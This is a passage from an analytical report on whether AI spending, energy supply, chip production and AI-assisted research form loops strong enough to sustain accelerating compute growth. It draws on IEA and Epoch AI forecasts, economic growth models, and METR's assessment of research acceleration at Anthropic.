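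Suppose factories can make 100 units of memory a year and customers want 150 at the old price. The memory makers order new factories to make another 50 a year, and the factories take two years to build. If demand grows by 20% a year, customers will want 216 units when the new factories open, and the shortage will have grown from 50 units to 66. If demand instead falls by 20% over the two years, customers will want 120 units, and 30 units of capacity will have no buyers.

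Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that today's memory shortage could lead to overcapacity, a pattern memory makers know well. That would be a disaster for the makers, who might stop adding capacity for years. AI developers that still had money would benefit, since cheap memory would let them buy more compute with each dollar.

Premise 2, that money becomes more chips and power, therefore depends on how much time the industry has. In 2026 alone, most of the extra money spent on memory went to higher prices. Over two or three years, the same spending can pay for new factories and will then produce far more chips. So far, AI has shortened chip design much more than the construction and manufacturing that follow.

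## Whether AI brings forth the energy it needs

AI chips need electricity, so premise 2 also requires AI companies' spending to increase the power supply. AI could increase it through two loops. In the energy demand loop, AI companies pay for more electricity, so other companies build power stations, and the extra power runs more AI. In the energy technology loop, AI makes energy projects cheaper or quicker to build, for instance by speeding up grid planning. Plenty of evidence supports the demand loop, but much of it is contracts rather than working power stations. The measured results of the technology loop are small.

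### How much electricity data centres use

Energy agencies give electricity use over a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt running all year comes to 8.76 TWh.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best-known estimates of data centres' electricity use worldwide. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

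Data centres are still a small part of world electricity use. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA puts world demand at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and expects it to grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year until 2030. On the IEA's forecasts, data centres account for about 93 TWh, or 8%, of that yearly growth.

Data centres' share of electricity use is much larger in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. Under the central forecast, data centres would cause about a third of the growth in US electricity use.

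Smith and colleagues forecast that US data centres will add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA forecasts that the whole world will add 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Both could be right only if almost all the growth were in the United States. The forecasts probably differ partly because Smith and colleagues start from planned chip shipments and leave out limits on grid power, whereas the IEA thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections have made very fast growth less likely.

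Forecasts for AI alone usually give capacity. *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* (Modern Power Systems) reports that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and Epoch AI put US AI capacity at about 5 GW in August 2025 and thought it could pass 50 GW by 2030. Anthropic expected the country to need at least 50 GW by 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

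Efficiency gains have not stopped this growth. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But a request to an agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and more people use AI every year.

### Contracts and power stations

AI companies rarely build large power stations themselves. They usually sign a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's electricity for many years. The plant's owner can borrow against the contract, much as lenders financed Anthropic's chips. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

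They have also signed large nuclear contracts. The table combines deals reported by TechInformed (*Meta lines up up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power*), World Nuclear News (*Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*) and the law firm Perkins Coie.

| Plant or developer | Buyer | Capacity | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche Peak, Texas | Amazon | up to 1.2 GW | running |
| Other Vistra plants | Meta | over 2.6 GW | running |
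| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | 1.1 GW | running |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | 1.9 GW | running |
| Oklo, Ohio | Meta | 1.2 GW | not built, full output due by 2034 |
| TerraPower | Meta | about 2.8 GW | not built |
| Kairos Power | Google | 0.5 GW | not built, due by 2035 |
| X-energy | Amazon | over 5 GW | not built, a goal for 2039 |

The contracts with running nuclear plants cover about 6.8 GW but add little electricity, because these reactors already supplied the grid. Other customers must now get their power elsewhere. The contracts may still bring some new supply later, since a guaranteed buyer makes it worthwhile to keep an old reactor open or raise its output. Vistra plans to do both, but its chief executive does not expect to focus on raising output until after 2028.

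Reopening a closed plant adds power. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reports that the United States is trying to revive three nuclear plants, partly for data centres. Together they would supply 2.25 GW, with backing from Microsoft and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) notes that no known commercial reactor has generated electricity again after its owner began to decommission it.

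One of the three is the former Three Mile Island unit 1 in Pennsylvania, now called Crane. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to a deal worth $16 billion to restart it, according to Latitude Media's *Meta strikes 6.6 GW nuclear deal to fuel its AI supercluster*. Crane should restart in 2027. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026), its owner, Constellation, got permission to transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to it from a plant in Philadelphia. These rights are valuable because new plants wait years for a grid connection.

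Data-centre operators' agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, which developers hope to build largely in factories, grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in April 2026. This is the largest nuclear figure but also the least certain, because the agreements take effect only if the projects meet certain conditions. Oklo hopes to open the first phase of its Ohio plant as early as 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. But in 2022 the US nuclear regulator rejected Oklo's application for an earlier project because it contained too little information.

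Gas has supplied power much sooner. The magazine article *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days.

The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply about 15 to 27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only around a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building, according to its satellite tracking. These plants need more equipment than grid-connected ones because no other power station can take over when a turbine fails. A site that needs 100 MW has to install 130 to 170 MW of generators. It often needs batteries too, since an AI data centre's demand can swing by more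 than half its rated power within a second.

The data centres also lag behind their announcements. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

The best evidence that spending on AI creates new energy supply may be that gas turbine makers are expanding production. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) reports that Siemens plans to raise its output from 17 GW a year in 2024 to over 30 GW by 2028. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year by then, and Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its production over two years. Only part of this expansion is for AI. Data centres accounted for an estimated 65% of Siemens' most recent orders, but GE Vernova said they made up "only a small portion" of its backlog.

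### What AI adds to energy production

When the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said in April 2026 that AI was "becoming an energy maker", his examples were next-generation reactors, flexible data centres and long-duration energy storage, all of which AI companies help to pay for. These examples are evidence for the demand loop, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can help engineers produce energy.

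Google reported in 2019 that a DeepMind system had raised the value of its wind power by roughly 20%, because better forecasts let Google promise deliveries a day ahead. The turbines produced no more electricity, however. In fusion, DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system could control the magnets that hold the hot gas in place. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used AI to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the gas away from it. Both teams worked on research machines, and no fusion reactor yet supplies a grid.

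Energy companies and governments are also trying newer AI systems. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports that the US government has funded AI tools for grid connection, and that Chinese state energy firms were "rushing" to adopt the AI platform DeepSeek. Adopting these systems increases the energy supply only if it shortens the queue for grid connection or raises a plant's output.

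The potential looks much larger than the results so far. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers use. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, almost four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. However, the estimate covers fuel as well as electricity, and much of the saving would be no use to a data centre. It also assumes that energy companies overcome the obstacles to using AI. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle.

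Grid planning is a promising area for AI because so much of the work is calculation. Before a power station can connect, engineers simulate how it would change the flow of electricity and work out which lines would need upgrades. Works in Progress reports that the median US project waited 55 months to connect by 2023, and that the median time from first request to signed agreement was 34 months. The two figures cover different projects, but they suggest that about 21 months come after the agreement, when much of the work is construction. Even if AI made the studies instantaneous, those 21 months would remain. Some of the first 34 would too, because developers take time to decide whether to go ahead.

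AI could also help reactor developers write licence applications, which might have helped Oklo in 2022. A licence only lets construction start, though.

Cheaper power would not help AI much. Epoch AI estimates that chips cost about ten times as much as power in today's leading data centres. If AI halved the price of electricity, the combined cost of chips and power would fall by less than 5%. The elasticity of this cost with respect to the price of power, the measure used for other loops, is about 0.09. So the technology loop would need to shorten construction times to have much effect on the growth of compute.

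### Queues, turbines and prices

Most US grids process connection requests in the order they arrive. This encourages developers to apply early and submit many requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. Developers withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, engineers may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. This lengthens the waits, which gives developers more reason to apply early.

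In October 2025, data centres with a total demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect in Texas, where the highest demand ever recorded on the main grid was 85.9 GW. Many will never be built. If these projects withdraw at the same 72% rate, about 40 GW will be left, which is still nearly half the record.

Generating power from gas on site avoids the queue for a grid connection but lengthens the queue for turbines. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Epoch AI gives lead times of 18 to 24 months for small turbines derived from jet engines and 36 to 48 months for larger plants, which also recover energy from their exhaust heat. AI companies often choose the small turbines because they arrive sooner, even though they can cost over 50% more. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have also become harder to get, according to the IEA.

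Shortages have pushed up prices. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, pays power stations to commit to being available when demand peaks. Works in Progress reports that the auction for these commitments cost $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. High prices should attract new power stations, but projects are stuck in a queue to connect to the grid. If 30% of the renewable projects in PJM's queue had connected, the auction would have cost 63% less.

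It is unclear how much AI has raised electricity prices. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Ostrovsky adds that some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

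*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites projections in a university study that data centres will raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030. That increase would do little to slow AI companies, which spend far more on chips than on electricity. It would affect households and ordinary businesses more, and their complaints have already led New York to pause new data centres.

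### Is power the binding limit?

Many people in the industry think power is the main limit on AI. Jensen Huang has said that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Sam Altman told Congress that the supply of energy will limit the supply of AI. Anthropic called meeting AI's needs "a significant challenge" for a country whose electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. These companies have a reason to stress the problem, since they would benefit from faster permits.

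Epoch AI's newsletter takes the opposite view, arguing that US power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices barely rose, and they should have climbed if demand had outgrown supply. AI companies can also afford to pay much more for power. Epoch AI estimates that chips cost ten times as much as power, so tripling the cost of power would raise the combined cost by only about 18%.

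Epoch AI then adds up possible sources for 100 GW of AI demand in 2030:

- **Gas:** GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, though for customers all over the world. Grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at times of peak demand.
- **Solar:** at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, the United States would install 200 GW in five years. Epoch AI counts only 40 GW of this, since solar panels produce much less than their rated power on average.
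- **Flexible demand:** grids have spare capacity for most of the year because their owners build them for the busiest hours. One study found that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, in reductions spread over about 85 hours, existing grids could supply another 76 GW.

The last item is the most doubtful. Epoch AI admits that the study may be too optimistic and that nobody has tried flexible demand on this scale. Google has agreed to it in Indiana and Tennessee, but technology companies objected when PJM proposed rules that could have made it compulsory.

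Works in Progress agrees with Epoch AI that the US has enough energy, but calls electricity the main bottleneck because new data centres and power stations can't connect to the grid quickly. It proposes auctioning faster places in the connection queue, so that the most valuable projects connect first. It also proposes connecting more power stations before grid upgrades are finished, provided they switch off when the lines are full. Texas already does this, which is a large part of why its queue moves faster than others.

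The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI companies can get new power. They can often outbid other customers for a turbine and buy a place near the front of a queue, but they can't get a large gas plant built by next month. Epoch AI expects these problems to add months rather than years to construction, and the evidence so far supports this. Epoch AI found that the power of the largest AI site still doubles about every ten months, and in 2026 the shortage of memory chips has been more serious than the shortage of power.

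But most of this evidence comes from a period when AI was a small customer. Adding 100 GW by 2030 would require US electricity use to grow by 2% to 3% a year, a rate last seen in the 1980s. Growth is already close to that. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts close to 2% this year. As AI's share grows, it will have fewer other customers to outbid, and further growth will depend on new factories and power lines. Epoch AI itself is sceptical of forecasts of around 250 GW.

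### Extrapolating to 2029

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips by their maximum rated power, then multiplies the result by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The estimate is higher than the power AI used, because some chips were not yet installed in a data centre and the rest did not always run at full power.

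If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as chip sales have since 2024, and compute per watt improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, then power use grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

| End of | AI power worldwide | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | |
| 2026 | 54 GW | 24 GW |
| 2027 | 97 GW | 43 GW |
| 2028 | 175 GW | 78 GW |
| 2029 | 315 GW | 140 GW |

US power stations supply about 465 GW on average, judging from Smith and colleagues' figures. The world's AI chips would therefore need about two-thirds as much power as the United States uses now. The IEA's forecast for 2030 works out to an average of only 108 GW for all data centres, including those not used for AI.

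AI would need 285 GW more power than in 2025, and the equipment now on order would not be enough to supply it. GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make about 190 GW of gas turbines from 2026 to 2029. If AI companies bought every one, and developers also finished the three US nuclear restarts and all 45 GW of conditional small reactors by 2029, the total would be about 240 GW. Solar farms, other turbine makers and China's power industry could fill the gap, but AI would take a very large share of the world's new generating equipment.

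The money might run out sooner. Epoch AI uses a figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for the cost of building data centres. At that rate, the 24 GW for 2026 would cost $720 billion, about what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend this year, so the extrapolation starts from a realistic level. But the 140 GW for 2029 would cost $4.2 trillion, almost six times as much.

The starting figure matters least. If AI used only 15 GW at the end of 2025, every date in the table would be about 14 months later. The growth rates matter more because their effects compound every year. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 1.4, the 2029 figure would be about 410 GW, and with a factor of 1.5 it would be about 230 GW. If compute doubled each year, the figure would be 125 GW. If compute grew 3.3 times a year, the average for chip sales from 2022 to 2025, it would be over 900 GW, about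 twice the electricity use of the whole United States.

The most important assumption is therefore how fast compute grows, which depends mainly on how fast spending rises. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, companies would buy about 37% more compute each year. Since chips become 40% more efficient each year, each year's purchases would need about as much power as the previous year's. AI would add roughly 13 GW a year, less than the capacity of the turbines GE Vernova alone plans to make annually, and would reach about 80 GW in 2029.

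## Whether the loops together are strong enough

The projection to 2029 holds only if spending on compute keeps rising steeply. Premise 4 is that the loops alone would sustain that rise. Each loop has a weak point, but their strengths add up, so several weak loops could cross the threshold together.

Economists have built models that add up the effects of the loops. Most test whether growth would speed up, not whether AI earns enough to replace the compute that wears out. Answering that second question requires company accounts.

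### How the loops add up

Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which progress in one kind of research speeds up others. Better chips can run more AI systems that do research, and these systems write better software, which gets more work out of every chip. AI also raises output in the rest of the economy, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. Diminishing returns slow this progress, because ideas get harder to find. If the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

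A simplified version with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector, including research, and the amount of work AI can do grows by 1%. The total work done in each sector then rises by about 0.1%. In the long run, this has four effects:

1. Chip research raises the compute that a dollar buys by 0.5%.
2. Software research makes AI 0.1% more efficient.
3. The economy produces 0.1% more goods and services.
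4. Other research raises output by a further 0.05%.

The extra output pays for 0.15% more compute. Together with the better chips and software, this means that an initial 1% increase in the work AI can do leads to a further 0.75% increase. The loops therefore have a total strength of 0.75, which is too weak for explosive growth. All four effects are proportional to the share of tasks that AI does, so the total reaches 1 when that share is about 13%.

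Chips have the largest effect because chip research has had unusually high returns. Forethought estimates a return of about 5, counting all the inputs to the research, meaning 1% more effort eventually makes chips 5% better. The return of 1 for software is the one Cunningham and colleagues use, and the figure for other research is a rough assumption. Even with a return of 5, progress slows if research effort stops growing, as with Moore's law.

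### Why 13% could be enough

The full model has the same threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that AI taking over 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and that 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

Growth rises steeply near the threshold because each round of growth sets off another that is almost as large. In the simplified version, a share of 7% gives the loops a strength of about 0.5, so each 1% of growth from outside the loops leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2% in total. At a share of 12%, the strength is 0.9 and the total is 10%. Neutrons in a subcritical reactor add up in the same way.

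It also matters which tasks AI takes over. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In the simplified version of their model the ratio is five, but chip research still has far more effect than anything else.

In the paper's fastest scenario, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector. In the simplified version, software research then contributes 1 to the total and the other sectors about 0.3, so the loops are well above the threshold. The paper's own simulation of this scenario reaches a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite, within six years. The paper warns that reaching that point could take many decades if the loops were only just strong enough.

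The money loop is much weaker by itself. If AI did no research on chips or software, only its effects on output would remain, and AI would have to do two-thirds of all tasks before the total reached 1. A company such as Anthropic can grow much faster than this suggests by taking a larger share of other people's spending, but the economy as a whole can't.

### Can plentiful AI work replace scarce human work?

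The 13% threshold depends on an assumption about how tasks combine, which Davidson and colleagues model with a standard formula called Cobb-Douglas. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in a hospital, such as keeping records and booking appointments, while doctors and nurses do the rest. Under this formula, the hospital could treat twice as many patients with the same doctors and nurses if it did about 200 times as much record-keeping and booking, which is not how real hospitals work.

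The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can make up for another. In the Cobb-Douglas formula it is 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it well below 1, so every task is a potential weak link. The scarcest task then limits output, however plentiful the others become.

The table shows the difference for a product that needs two equally important tasks. AI does one of them, and people do a fixed amount of the other.

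| Amount of AI work | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | just under 2 |

With the lower elasticity, the loop weakens as it runs. At first, 1% more AI work raises output by 0.5%. Once there is 100 times as much AI work, another 1% raises output by only 0.01%. If AI's task initially accounted for 2% of costs instead of half, unlimited free AI work would raise output by only about 2%.

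Research has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that economic growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on US data going back to 1950. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation comes from moving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with the same improvements in machines and workers.

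These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. So they also find a loop, which they call a flywheel, that speeds up growth. They disagree with Davidson and colleagues mainly about how long the speed-up takes.

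### Automating the weak links

Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links are important in the economics of AI, but they argue that AI can offset them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

In the example with the elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double if people still do half the tasks, rise tenfold if they do a tenth, and rise a hundredfold if they do a hundredth. If the share of tasks that people do halved every year, the maximum output would double every year. Weak links therefore limit growth severely when automation stalls, but much less when it keeps spreading.

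Historical evidence supports part of this reply, since most past productivity growth came from extending automation to new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes one way automation could keep spreading. In its model, using AI produces data, which improves AI and lets it take over more tasks. Even when tasks are weak links, AI improves as fast at the tasks it is about to take over as at those it already does, so automation continues.

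That is possible in theory, but nobody has shown that automation will spread this fast across the economy. However, Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023, before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, so the past may be a poor guide to the future. Their assumption about weak links is still more realistic than the one behind the 13% threshold, which is best read as the point at which explosive growth becomes possible if nothing gets in the way.

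### Too many researchers

Most of these models also make the doubtful assumption that adding researchers always speeds up progress by a similar proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results.

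Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. Even if every engineer alive worked on it, its productivity wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times. AI research has similar delays, since one experiment often depends on the result of the last.

Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, let more researchers work at once. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

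- If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models are right.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but the rate won't keep rising.

Researchers have barely studied which case applies. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share results instantly. But copies of one model also have the same blind spots, so a million of them may have fewer different ideas than a million people.

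### The 15% test

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when AI gets slightly better, so they don't need to count automated tasks. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

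They calculate the strength of the software loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. **The return on research is about 1.** AI algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, while the staff and compute for research have also tripled.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on ability is about 6.5.** Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add 0.065 ECI points, so tripling their efficiency adds about seven points.
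3. **The effect of ability on research is unknown.** Call it x, the proportional increase in research productivity from one more ECI point.

The loop sustains an acceleration if 1 × 6.5 × x is greater than 1, so x must be more than about 0.15. That means each new point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate x from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that AI made no difference in February 2025 and that the whole gain came with the 16 points since then, which works out at 9% a point, compounded. This gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. The loop would pass the test only if the engineers had become more than nine times as productive.

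Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. If output doubled over 16 points, the gain would be only about 4% per point.

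But 9% is an average. The loop's current strength depends on the latest points, which have probably helped researchers more than the earlier ones. The return on research is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than before, algorithms must also improve faster to keep the return at 1.

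The software loop may also depend on the hardware loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms but get little benefit from them until somebody built more compute.

### Putting the money loop back

The 15% test leaves out money and hardware. It treats compute as fixed, partly for simplicity and partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower. This is a serious omission when the question is whether all the loops together are strong enough.

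Cunningham and colleagues' fuller formula adds the money loop to the software loop. The strength of the money loop's main part is 6.5 times the proportional increase in AI companies' budgets from one more ECI point. They don't estimate this increase, but their paper contains enough information for a rough estimate.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in at most 19 months, or at least ten points a year. If other companies' models improved equally fast, revenue rose by no more than about 11% per point, and the money loop had a strength of at most 0.7. Adding the software loop's 0.6 gives a combined strength of at most 1.3, an upper limit that is above the threshold.

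The total is probably too high. It counts all the growth in revenue as the result of better models, although some came from customers who had only just heard of the products. If better models caused half the growth, the total would be about 0.95. The formula also leaves out the memory shortage, which weakens the money loop. But it omits two effects that would raise the total, AI's contribution to chip research and the extra experiments that more revenue pays for.

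These figures are too rough to show whether the total is above or below 1. They do show that the total could be above 1 even if the software loop alone is below the threshold, because the money loop could make up the difference.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Newer evidence suggests that the software loop has become stronger. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their central estimate is that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

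The result depends on how METR analyses the tests. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

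Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies for researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

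1. Ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work at four to nine times their old speed.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need to be about ten times as fast.

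Anthropic's staff say the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which fits this estimate surprisingly well. Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier staff report of a fourfold gain, so if both reports are accurate, productivity has tripled since then. That increase passes the 15% test if the internal models are fewer than eight ECI points ahead of Opus 4.8. However, self-reports are weak evidence, because people often overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

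Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the growth rate doesn't show that the rate will keep rising. By her reasoning, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Her second step also uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which researchers' work can make up for scarce compute. If their work makes up for it less easily than the formula assumes, researchers need a larger speed-up to double progress, and doubling it again becomes harder.

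The doubling also doesn't meet the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's compute and staff kept growing. And it applies to tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help AI research from broader ones useful in the wider economy. If only the narrow ones speed up, AI could improve rapidly at writing training software while the money loop hardly changes.

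### Forethought's odds

Forethought gives rough odds that each loop could produce accelerating progress. The odds depend on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Progress can accelerate only if r is above 1.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% |
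| Software and chip technology | sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | sum of the three | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from the return of 5 on all inputs to chip research. Forethought reduces this to 3 because AI would replace only the human work, which it assumes is 60% of the inputs. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. Finally, it lowers the figure to 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. The odds are only 65% despite this high figure, partly because many experts think that today's chip technology is close to its physical limits.

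For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so r would be at least 1. Better robots would raise r. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The odds apply only if AI has already taken over all the work in the loop, so the actual chances are lower. For chip production, this work includes building a chip factory with robots and no people. Forethought also deliberately ignores regulation and other human obstacles. If there were a 50% chance of such robots in the next 20 years, the chance that chip production would start to accelerate by itself in that time would be at most 40%.

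The three loops aren't independent, because all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. Forethought therefore thinks that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more likely than separate estimates of each loop would suggest.

### What each model includes

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a three-part simulator that represents more of the physical build-out than the other models do. The first part converts investment in chips, data centres and research into compute and better algorithms. The second estimates how many tasks AI can then automate, and the third calculates how much the economy produces and reinvests in AI as a result.

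In GATE, rapid expansion is more expensive because factories and data centres are hard to build quickly. Users can also set limits on chip efficiency and on how easily AI can replace human work, and the model accounts for energy shortages and the heat computers give off.

GATE is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that a planner who can foresee the results decides how much to invest for everyone's benefit, whereas real investors have to guess. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment. GATE also ignores shortages of training data.

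| Model | What it includes | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Research on software, chips and other technology, and money | Plentiful AI work makes up for scarce human work | Explosive growth once AI does 13% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation of research and production | Every task is a weak link | 2.5% growth by 2075, or infinite income around 2060 |
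| Cunningham and colleagues | Software only, in the 15% test | Compute stays fixed | 9% a point, below the 15% needed |
| Trammell | Research by AI | Only so many researchers can work at once | Explosive growth, or a single rise in the growth rate |
| Forethought | Software, chip technology and chip production | AI does all the work, and no human obstacles | 50% to 90% odds of acceleration |
| *GATE* | Software, chips, money and energy limits | A planner invests for everyone's benefit | Depends on the user's settings |

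The most extreme result, a singularity within six years, comes from a calculation that leaves out weak links. At the pace of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, six years is also too short for two full turns of the chip technology loop, so an acceleration that fast would have to come mostly from software running on chips that companies already have or have ordered. If the hardware loops had to supply the missing strength, the acceleration would probably take a decade or more, even if the loops' combined strength were above 1.

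## Whether regulation and public opposition slow the build-out

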